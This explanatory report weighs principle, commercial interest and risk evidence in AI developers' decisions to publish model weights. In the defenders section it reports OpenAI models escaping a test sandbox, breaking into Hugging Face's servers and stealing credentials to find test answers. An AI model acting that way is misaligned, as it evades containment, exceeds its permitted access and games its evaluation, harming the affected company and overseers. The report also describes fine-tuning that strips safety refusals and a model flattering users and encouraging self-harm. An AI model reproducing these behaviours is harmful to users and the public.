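# Why AI developers publish model weights: principle, business interest and evidence of risk

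## What does a developer decide when it publishes a model's weights?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what the model does. A chatbot uses billions of them to calculate its answer to a question. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the weights are stored as a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the developer. Many companies therefore guard their weights as a trade secret. Others, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, have published weights for anyone to download. OpenAI has published the weights of some models and kept those of others secret.

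An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and outsiders use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The choice matters more as open-weight models approach the frontier, the level of the most capable models at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

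### Degrees of access

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what has been released. Open-source software lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code from which a program is built. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include its training data and training code, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave these out. (Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.) With the weights alone, a user can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what went into it. The missing parts matter less for misuse, because the weights are enough to adapt the model to a new purpose.

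A developer can choose among several levels of access, from full secrecy to full release. It can keep a model for its own staff. It can sell access through an API and let customers fine-tune the model there, meaning train it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. It can give the weights only to vetted researchers, which is called gated access. It can publish the weights, or publish the data and code as well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on a server, though attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions. In a staged release, the developer widens access one step at a time and watches what users do at each step.

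Some steps toward openness give up much more control than others. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. Until then, a developer can update its filters, cut off a customer, watch for abuse or shut the model down, but it loses all of these powers once the weights are out. A developer that waits forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime but can still publish later, whereas it cannot reverse publication.

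### What changes on release

The plainest change is that a developer can no longer recall a model once it has published the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working.

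Publishing the weights also makes safeguards easier to remove. Hosted safeguards, such as a filter that reads each request and answer or a team that bans abusive accounts, operate outside the model, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights and come with the file, but fine-tuning can remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently undone the best current methods within dozens of training steps, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. Some developers of defences report much better figures, but when a second team attacks these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Even a defence that held for thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to stop them refusing,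 and these versions are in circulation.

Tse and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

Refusals fail in closed models too, since users keep finding prompts that get round them. Tse and colleagues judge that the largest open-weight models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and skill. But one capable group can strip a model's refusals and pass the result on to others, who then need only the means to run it.

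The developer also can't see what people do with the model when it runs on someone else's machine. A company that offers a model through an API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account, though it still sees little of what happens downstream. Running a model privately may appeal to both a hospital with confidential records and a fraudster.

The developer's remaining control is the licence, the legal terms attached to the download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives the example of Meta's Llama models, whose terms prohibited military use. Chinese researchers allegedly built a military tool on Llama anyway. A licence may restrain a large company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it does little against a user whom the developer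 cannot identify or take to court.

### A fault found after release: Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 illustrates these losses. The company Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge index of images and captions from the web. In December 2023, Thiel compared the index with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material and found many hundreds of matches (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). 404 Media put the total at more than 3,000 suspected instances, of which outside parties confirmed about a third (*Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*).

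The organisation behind LAION-5B withdrew the index immediately, but the model stayed up for another eight months. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway took it off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining. By then it was the most popular image generator on the site, with over 6 million downloads in a month. That figure comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion article by campaigners who had pressed the platforms to drop the model. The campaigners also found that Civitai, a rival site, still offered the model and hundreds of derivatives.

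The withdrawal did not last even on Hugging Face. Early in 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) recorded more than 3 million monthly downloads of the same base model there, so someone must have re-uploaded it. The study also found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, mostly on Civitai, built to depict identifiable people. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Civitai later banned such variants, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 of them had moved to Hugging Face.

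Stability AI took some precautions when it released the first Stable Diffusion models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and a filter against explicit images. Users could easily switch the filter off, and Stability AI reported no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) aimed at sexual images of real people. OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2, released four months before the first Stable Diffusion, let some explicit images through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Closed access does not explain all of that difference, because OpenAI had also filtered explicit images out of the training data. Developers of open-weight models can take the same precaution, and its effect stays with the model after release.

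### Three reasons to publish, and how to tell them apart

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should decide whether to publish a model's weights by finding out what the model can do, and that they often do not. They think openness should rest on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, "not ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure", and they propose tiers of access to match. The phrase usefully separates motives that usually occur together, but it is also loaded. A scientist who thinks research should be public would not call that belief an ideology, and the rule that a model must stay closed until someone shows it to be safe also depends on a value judgement about who carries the burden of proof.

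This report uses three neutral terms for the considerations behind a decision to publish weights. A *commitment to openness* is a belief, held before the model is tested, that its weights should be published as a matter of principle or precedent. *Commercial interest* is the expectation that publishing will make the company money, for instance by raising demand for something else it sells. *Evidence about risk* means findings on the harm this particular model could do once its weights are published.

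Principle, business interest and evidence of risk can all contribute to the same decision. A company may believe in open research, expect free weights to bring it customers, and test the model carefully before release, and none of these makes the others insincere. Some reasons are hard to classify. For example, developers sometimes say that public scrutiny uncovers faults better than internal testing can. A developer can hold this general view about safety without having examined the model it is releasing, so unless the claim comes with evidence about that model, it belongs with the commitment to openness.

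Motives are hard to observe from outside, and a company has every reason to present a profitable decision as a principled one. Procedure leaves more traces. The test used from here on is therefore about procedure, and it is this reference's own. A decision was risk-based to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. **A criterion existed beforehand.** The developer had fixed, before the results came in, what level of dangerous ability would change its plans. Many large developers now publish rules of this kind. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments: if a model crosses a set threshold, say in helping with biological weapons, then certain measures follow. Without a prior threshold, a developer can draw the line wherever the results happen to fall.

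2. **The developer tested the model as outsiders could modify it.** That means with the filters off, the refusals trained away and, ideally, with further training towards the harmful task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists such testing, including "deliberate retraining for harm", among its priorities for open-weight models. It has been rare. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

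3. **Some result would have stopped the release.** This is the hardest condition to establish, since it concerns something that did not happen. A delay after a bad result counts in favour, and so does an earlier model held back under the same rule. A launch that was going ahead whatever the tests found counts against.

4. **Outsiders can check the result.** They need the methods and findings, or an independent evaluator who has had proper access. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying documentation mentioned no safety evaluations. The newsletter Transformer, in *The problem with DeepSeek*, allowed that the company might have run some and kept them to itself, but nobody outside could know. Open weights do let anyone run tests of their own afterwards, by which time the answer can no longer affect the decision.

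A developer can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and they measure how it decided, not whether it decided well. A company could meet all four and still set its threshold far too high, while another could publish a small, weak model without testing it and do no harm. The conditions apply equally to a decision to keep weights closed, which may be based as little on evidence as a decision to publish them.

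Stable Diffusion's early versions do badly by this standard. They fail the second condition because a beta test with the filter in place provides little evidence about a model whose users can remove the filter. Outsiders had nothing to check because the developers published no red-teaming for the relevant harm. The developers might have found what Thiel later found if they had examined the training data before release, when they could still have acted on it.

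## What are the arguments for open release, and how good is the evidence for them?

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, set out the usual arguments for publishing model weights in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, let outsiders examine models, prevent power from concentrating in a few hands and help defenders against attackers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, replied within days on the company's website. He accepted much of what the signatories say about access, competition and control, but disputed their claims about safety.

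Some of these arguments are factual claims that evidence could settle, and others rest on values. They also differ in how much the benefit depends on publishing a given model's weights. In some cases, a cheap hosted service, gated access for vetted users or the release of a weaker model might bring the same benefit at less risk.

### Cheaper and wider access

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task. The part about price has good support. Once a developer has published a model, any company with suitable hardware can offer it as a service, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of the computing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found open models 90% cheaper than closed models of the same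 measured ability. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many models. Closed models there cost six times as much on average, although open models typically matched the best closed ones on benchmarks within three to six months.

Customers nevertheless sent about 80% of their traffic to closed models. Nagle and Yue calculate that customers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. This figure is extrapolated from under 1% of the market, and Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some of the money may have bought things that benchmarks miss, such as reliability or avoiding the trouble of switching. Nagle also lists an affiliation with the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter. Nagle and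 Yue put the value that open models already delivered at no more than $1.23 billion, so most of the potential benefit was still unrealized in 2025.

Customers have since moved away from the closed models of the four leading US developers, at least on OpenRouter. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that these models' share of its traffic fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026.

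Low prices do not depend on published weights, however. Taboga compares the cost of running one large set of benchmark tests on several models in July 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $2,437 and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $712, while Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, cost $640. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, traces a 600-fold fall in the price of processing text between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, both closed models. Publication does give users some protection against price rises, because a closed developer can raise its price, whereas competition among hosts ties the price of an open model to the cost of renting chips.

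The evidence that publication widens access is weaker than the evidence on price. A download costs nothing, but running a large model takes expensive hardware and people who know how to use it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and recorded which models the researchers had used. In every year studied, countries whose researchers relied more on open-weight language models were richer. Where the open-weight share was ten percentage points higher, GDP per head was 20% to 33% higher. Use of closed models had the weakest link with wealth, which makes sense because users of a paid API don't need their own hardware to run the model. These are correlations, but they suggest that a university in a poor country may gain more from a cheap API than from a free download.

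Running open models can save heavy users a lot of money if they already own the hardware. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, one user estimated that processing eight billion tokens (the fragments of text in which services measure use) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest API. For firms, open weights replace API fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws.

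Economists also disagree about how much lower prices increase use. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter traffic, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. The *State of AI* figure compares different models, so it partly reflects that expensive models tend to be better, and Demirer and colleagues call their estimate preliminary. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they had to infer the benefit to the economy as a whole from research on open-source software and open science.

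Much of the argument from access would still hold if developers published only weaker models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that open models lead at low and moderate cost, while closed models lead at the highest performance. The signatories of the Microsoft letter themselves advise organisations to save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller, specialised ones elsewhere. On that reasoning, good models somewhat behind the frontier would deliver most of the savings.

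### Competition

The signatories also expect open weights to create competition among developers and among the firms that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Amodei agrees, "at least for some use cases". Hardly anyone in the dispute questions whether competition is good, so the disagreement is about how much of it open weights create.

The market has become less concentrated. Du measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. It fell from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to 2,086 at the start of 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. It is harder to say how much of this open weights caused. Du finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its V2 model at $0.14 per million tokens. But OpenAI launched the closed GPT-4o the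 same month, offering the abilities of GPT-4 for $5 instead of $30. With only 60 prices to work from, Du cannot separate the effects of the two launches. DeepSeek also sold V2 through its own service, and its low price there may have mattered more than its published weights.

Better evidence comes from the number of suppliers. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rapid growth in models, developers and hosting companies mainly to entrants with open models. Competition among hosting companies depends on released weights, because dozens of hosts cannot offer the same model if its developer keeps the weights private. Developers can compete with closed models, as xAI and Google do against OpenAI.

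Taboga raises the main objection, that customers buy a service and the weights are only part of it. They also want tools, fast and reliable servers, and a supplier they can hold to a contract, and publishing weights provides none of these. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the leading US developers' closed models lost share on OpenRouter, but their traffic there grew nearly fortyfold. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, share prices fell most for other Chinese developers of open-weight models. Z.ai's parent fell 35% and MiniMax 17%, while contracts tied to the future value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Other news was moving markets that week, and Taboga does not treat the falls as proof, but they fit the idea that an open release puts the most pressure on firms that sell similar products.

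Supporters can answer that competition helps customers even if it doesn't reduce the leaders' market share, because a customer who could switch gets better terms without switching. That is plausible, but Demirer and colleagues also find that most firms still concentrate their use on a single model.

### Freedom from dependence on one supplier

Customers who depend on one model can lose access to it, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, for every foreign national inside or outside the country. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic, which had offered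 the model to hundreds of millions of people, called the finding narrow and the order a misunderstanding. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 was to return the next day.

European politicians came to agree with what supporters of open weights had been telling them. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, as saying that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the shutdown as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, and calls for a more autonomous and open European digital sector.

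Providers also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of papers using closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement. A third relied on one that was no longer available. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used from these providers were still available, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

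So the risk is real, and downloading the weights reduces it. A hospital with the weights and the hardware to run them can keep using the model whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. A second closed supplier offers less protection than it seems to, because suppliers in one country can become unavailable at the same time. According to DW, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But the weights need not be public to protect the hospital. A contract that placed a copy on its own machines would work just as well, if the developer were willing to sell one and its government allowed the sale.

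CFG, the think tank that published *Beyond the Binary*, objects that Europeans who uncritically adopt Chinese open-weight models exchange one dependency for another. The new dependency is less severe, since nobody in China can switch off a copy held in Europe. But the copy will become outdated, and its owner must still rely on someone else to publish a newer model. A government that has a large model may also lack the chips to run it for many people. Nolan cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

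How much ability to give up for this insurance depends on the customer's preferences. Users in *Open AI in the Wild* valued control and privacy but complained that open models were generally less capable than closed ones. A bank may reasonably accept a weaker model that it controls, while a software company may reasonably prefer the best model and take the risk. For many customers, an older or smaller open model would be an adequate fallback during a three-week outage.

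### Research and outside scrutiny

Some research is impossible without weights. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, and Tse and colleagues point out that part of this work requires direct access to the model's parameters, which an API does not give. Much work on altering how a model behaves also requires this access. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of half a million papers, found that scientists had customised 40% of the open models they adopted and 18% of the closed ones.

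Published weights also help other scientists repeat an experiment, because a saved copy does not change or disappear. Dong and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be fully reproduced, partly because some model versions had been retired. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore advises researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can and to justify any exception.

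Scientists are using open-weight models more, but apparently not because they have taken this advice. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles. Among papers that used a single family of language models, the share using an open-weight family reached 44.0% in the first half of 2026. Nearly half of those used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, while use of Western open families such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral fell from the year before. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Dunivin concludes that cost, performance, language and local availability explain the trend better than a turn towards open science.

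A developer could meet part of this need without publishing the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which outsiders see only a model's answers, from grey-box access to some internal signals and white-box access to all of them. White-box access for vetted researchers would allow most tests of a model's internals, but developers rarely grant it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current outside evaluations. Gated access also lets the developer choose who scrutinizes its model, which is the strongest reason to prefer publication for this purpose.

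A weaker model would often serve researchers just as well. In the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, 44% of the open models of known size had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small enough for a single good graphics card. The exception is research on abilities or faults that appear only in the strongest models.

Supporters of openness often go further and argue that scrutiny makes the models safer. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) says that closed systems make security "a matter of faith in a brand". The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that more secure systems can be built on open ones because anyone can examine them. Supporters usually compare open models to open-source software such as Linux, whose users find and repair flaws.

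The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code line by line and send a correction to the people who maintain it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Thiel could trace the abuse images behind Stable Diffusion only because the index of training pictures was public, which is rare, and the discovery did not stop the model from circulating. Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, but offers no measurements either. A developer who publishes a model on the ground that outsiders will make it safe is relying on work that nobody has yet done and may never do, so the decision rests on a commitment to openness rather than on evidence about the model.

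### Dispersal of power

According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from concentrating on a massive scale. The Brookings commentary similarly argues that if a handful of closed developers dominate American AI, they may capture their regulators and shape the rules to keep newcomers out. Some of the forum users in *Open AI in the Wild* call the filters on closed models "paternalistic" and want to set their own safety standards.

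This is ultimately a value judgement about who should decide what people may do with AI, so no benchmark could refute it. Someone can hold it while accepting that openness will cause some harm, just as one can defend the privacy of letters while knowing that criminals also write them. This is the most reasoned form of the commitment to openness, but people who hold it should say how much harm they would accept.

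The argument depends on published weights spreading power, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Dong and colleagues measured how unevenly the use of each type of model is spread across research institutions, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to nearly 1 (one institution accounts for all use). In 2026, small open models and closed models both scored about 0.82, while open models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90. Use of the largest open models was more concentrated than use of closed ones, though it had become less concentrated since the large open models first appeared. Dunivin's figures show that supply was concentrated too, with one company providing half of the open-weight models that researchers chose as their only family.

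Sceptics conclude that power lies with whoever owns the chips and can train the next model. Amodei's main fear about power is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, a risk he thinks does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He adds that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army.

Open weights cannot prevent that, but they do take away a narrower power, the ability to refuse access. The company that trained a published model cannot deny it to a particular newspaper, opposition party or foreign hospital, and neither can the company's government, at least where the user already has a copy and can run it. A cheap service leaves this power in place, since the provider can close an account, and gated access makes the power explicit.

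Publishing a weak model would do little to reduce the concentration of power. Unlike the argument from access, the argument from power is therefore a reason to publish the most capable models, which could also do the most harm if misused. People who rely on this argument disagree most directly with those who would make release depend on tests.

### Help for defenders

The clearest case of an open model helping a defender is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. The models escaped the sealed-off test environment and reached the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. They got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code, then collected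 passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face shut out the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

After an AI-based monitoring system alerted Hugging Face to an intruder, the company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)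 reports that the analysis took hours with AI instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials had to leave the company's systems. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one.

The Microsoft letter, published eight days later, makes the general claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open weights provide them. It adds that closed models can fail too. The intrusion supports this, since it began inside a test run by a developer of closed models.

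It is still one incident, described by a company whose business is hosting open models. Hugging Face writes that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company needed a model that would handle attack code and a way to keep the data in-house. A closed developer could provide such a model by lifting its filters for defenders it had vetted in advance. Hugging Face's preference for local analysis does require weights on its own machines, but the model did not have to be the best available. Taboga notes that GLM-5.2 scored about five points below the best closed model on a common index of ability.

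A small firm has little hope of getting vetted access if even a well-known company could not get its requests through during an emergency. But GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would process attack code, which also makes it useful to intruders. Counting the defenders who benefit therefore can't show whether open release improves security overall unless someone also counts the attackers, and neither the signatories nor their critics have published such a count.

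Defenders also get no head start if everyone receives a model on the same day. With staged release, they could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones in July 2026. That delay gives defenders some time, provided the closed models' filters allow defensive work.

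Amodei's main counter-example is biological weapons. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can repair millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating a population takes much longer, and giving every laboratory the same model would not remove the delay.

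The asymmetry is a good reason not to apply conclusions from computer security to biology. It does not show that any existing open-weight model could give an attacker this help, and Amodei does not claim that it does. He presents it as a worry and wants developers to test for it before releasing any model, open or closed. He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The signatories favour testing too, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The signatories and Amodei disagree partly about when the evidence is needed, since a developer cannot withdraw the weights if harm is demonstrated only after release.

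## What does a company gain by giving its weights away?

Most of the benefits of open release go to people other than the developer, who paid for the training. Matt Garman, chief executive of the cloud company AWS, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, which quotes him, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". RedMonk is an analyst firm whose clients include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. A company that publishes weights for commercial reasons expects to earn the money back elsewhere.

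### Selling what goes with the model

Two products are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with models and chips. If a chip maker publishes a capable model, companies that would have paid a closed developer's fee can run the published model instead, paying only for the computing. Some tasks that were too expensive become worthwhile, so people run models more often and demand for chips rises. The chip maker gives up the fee it could have charged for the model but earns more on hardware.

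Nvidia is the obvious example. RedMonk thinks the company wants to sell as much hardware as possible and that its margins can cover the cost of developing models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia will spend $26 billion on open models over five years, citing a financial filing and interviews that executives gave to Wired. But according to *Nvidia Open-Weight Models*, a blog post that quotes the filing, the $26 billion refers to long-term cloud computing contracts, which Nvidia expects to support its research and its own cloud service. The filing does not set the sum aside for open models.

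Nvidia gains from anyone's open model, but it also has reasons to pay for its own. The best open models now come from Chinese companies, some of which are building alternatives to Nvidia's chips and software. *Open-Source Speed Demon* mentions a report that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model entirely on Huawei chips. If the most popular free models ran best on Huawei's chips, they would raise demand for those chips instead of Nvidia's. Nvidia also learns from building its own models. NVIDIA's *Open Secret* credits the company's Nemotron models with the discovery of a more compact number format for training, which is influencing the design of its future systems.

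Whether cheap models increase chip sales depends on why they are cheap. If a developer only gives up its fee, each task needs as much computing as before, so any growth in use increases chip sales. If the model needs less computing, sales rise only if use grows faster than the computing per task falls. Investors doubted that it would when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with low prices and low reported training costs, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the following eighteen months.

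Cloud companies and consultancies can use the same mechanism. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. IBM publishes small models called Granite and sells consulting and software around them. RedMonk reasons that a client who relies on Granite is more closely tied to IBM than one who relies on someone else's model. Competing hosts can offer the same weights, which is a weakness of this approach.

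### Weakening rivals that sell access

A company can also publish a model to limit what its rivals can charge. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls this "layer defense", in which a company that is strong in one layer of an industry pays for open-source work in another to make that other layer a commodity. For instance, an advertising platform that uses language models in all its products would rather choose among many interchangeable models than depend on one supplier that can raise its price.

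The threat of switching is enough for this to work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and ran on a rented machine for about $15,000 a month. A customer paying much more than that for GPT-3.5-level work had good reason to ask for a discount. The same survey cites industry reports that since early 2025 DeepSeek's prices have anchored what Chinese developers charge, even for customers who never moved to DeepSeek.

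The tactic also lowers the price of the publisher's own model, so it suits companies that earn their money elsewhere. Share prices around the announcement of Kimi K3 fit this, though they are not proof. Z.ai's parent and MiniMax, which fell most, sell little besides models. Alibaba fell only 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, while Xiaomi rose 3.9%. These three run large AI laboratories that publish good open models, but they also sell cloud services, apps or phones. Taboga concludes that open weights move profits from one part of the industry to another rather than eliminate them.

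### Developers, staff and attention

An engineer who adapts a model writes tests, tools and instructions for it, so its next version will probably be easier to adopt than an unfamiliar competitor. If enough engineers do this, the model's formats and conventions become the standard. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026. *Open (for Business)* (2023), an early critique, argues that large companies use openness to set standards and benefit from outside contributors' free labour.

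Rivals can use that work too. NVIDIA says that Qwen helped improve Nemotron's training data, and that DeepSeek's R1 led it to build new datasets for mathematics, code and reasoning. A closed developer, by contrast, sees how customers use its service and can keep what it learns to itself.

Openness can also make it easier for customers to leave. Xu and colleagues study this with a two-period mathematical model. A developer sets a fee and a level of openness, a customer builds an application on the developer's model, and a rival model appears in the second period. Openness makes the application cheaper to build, but some of what the developer discloses also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The customer's experience with the original model discourages switching, because part of it would be useless with the rival's.

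The developer's best strategy depends on how much of that experience the customer would lose:

- If the customer would lose little, the developer cannot keep it at a reasonable cost. It opens fully, charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer go. Xu and colleagues call this *Harvest*.
- If the customer would lose more, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less, which makes leaving harder (*Defend*).
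- If the customer would lose a great deal, the developer can afford to disclose more again. It charges a low fee at first so that the customer builds up experience, then collects fees in the second period (*Dominate*).

A company may therefore be very open because it expects to lose its customers anyway, or fairly open because it is confident of keeping them. Openness here includes documentation and tools as well as weights, and the developer always charges a fee, so the results apply only loosely to weights that are free to download.

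Publishing may also help a company hire, since researchers like to do work that others can see and build on. This benefit is hard to measure. Attention is easier to observe, and it matters most to a company that is behind. Few customers will try a little-known developer's paid service if its model is slightly worse than the leader's, but if the weights are free, thousands of people may test the model and write about the results. Taboga notes that in the days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the company was reportedly planning to list its shares at a valuation of about $30 billion.

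### Why a leader has less reason to publish

A follower gives up little by publishing, because few customers would have paid for its model. A company with one of the best models gives up a great deal. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, express this as a game between a developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model. Openness, ω, runs from 0 to 1, and the developer's income is

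(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × *r*,

where *r* is the revenue that the adapted model earns. The developer's share is close to δ, its negotiated cut, when the model is nearly closed. When the model is fully open the share is ε, which stands for indirect rewards such as reputation. Opening the model also shifts the cost of running it to users, but the developer has to spend more on documentation and on managing the risks of release.

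Qiu and colleagues find that developers of weak models often choose partial openness, because they need the specialist's improvements to earn anything. Developers whose models start out stronger generally prefer to keep them closed, even when the reputational reward is high, because they can sell access without outside help. The researchers point out that companies behave this way. Google, for example, publishes weaker models and sells access to its strongest ones. The game is highly simplified, and its cost formulas were chosen partly to make the equations solvable, so the match with real behaviour is encouraging but does not confirm the explanation.

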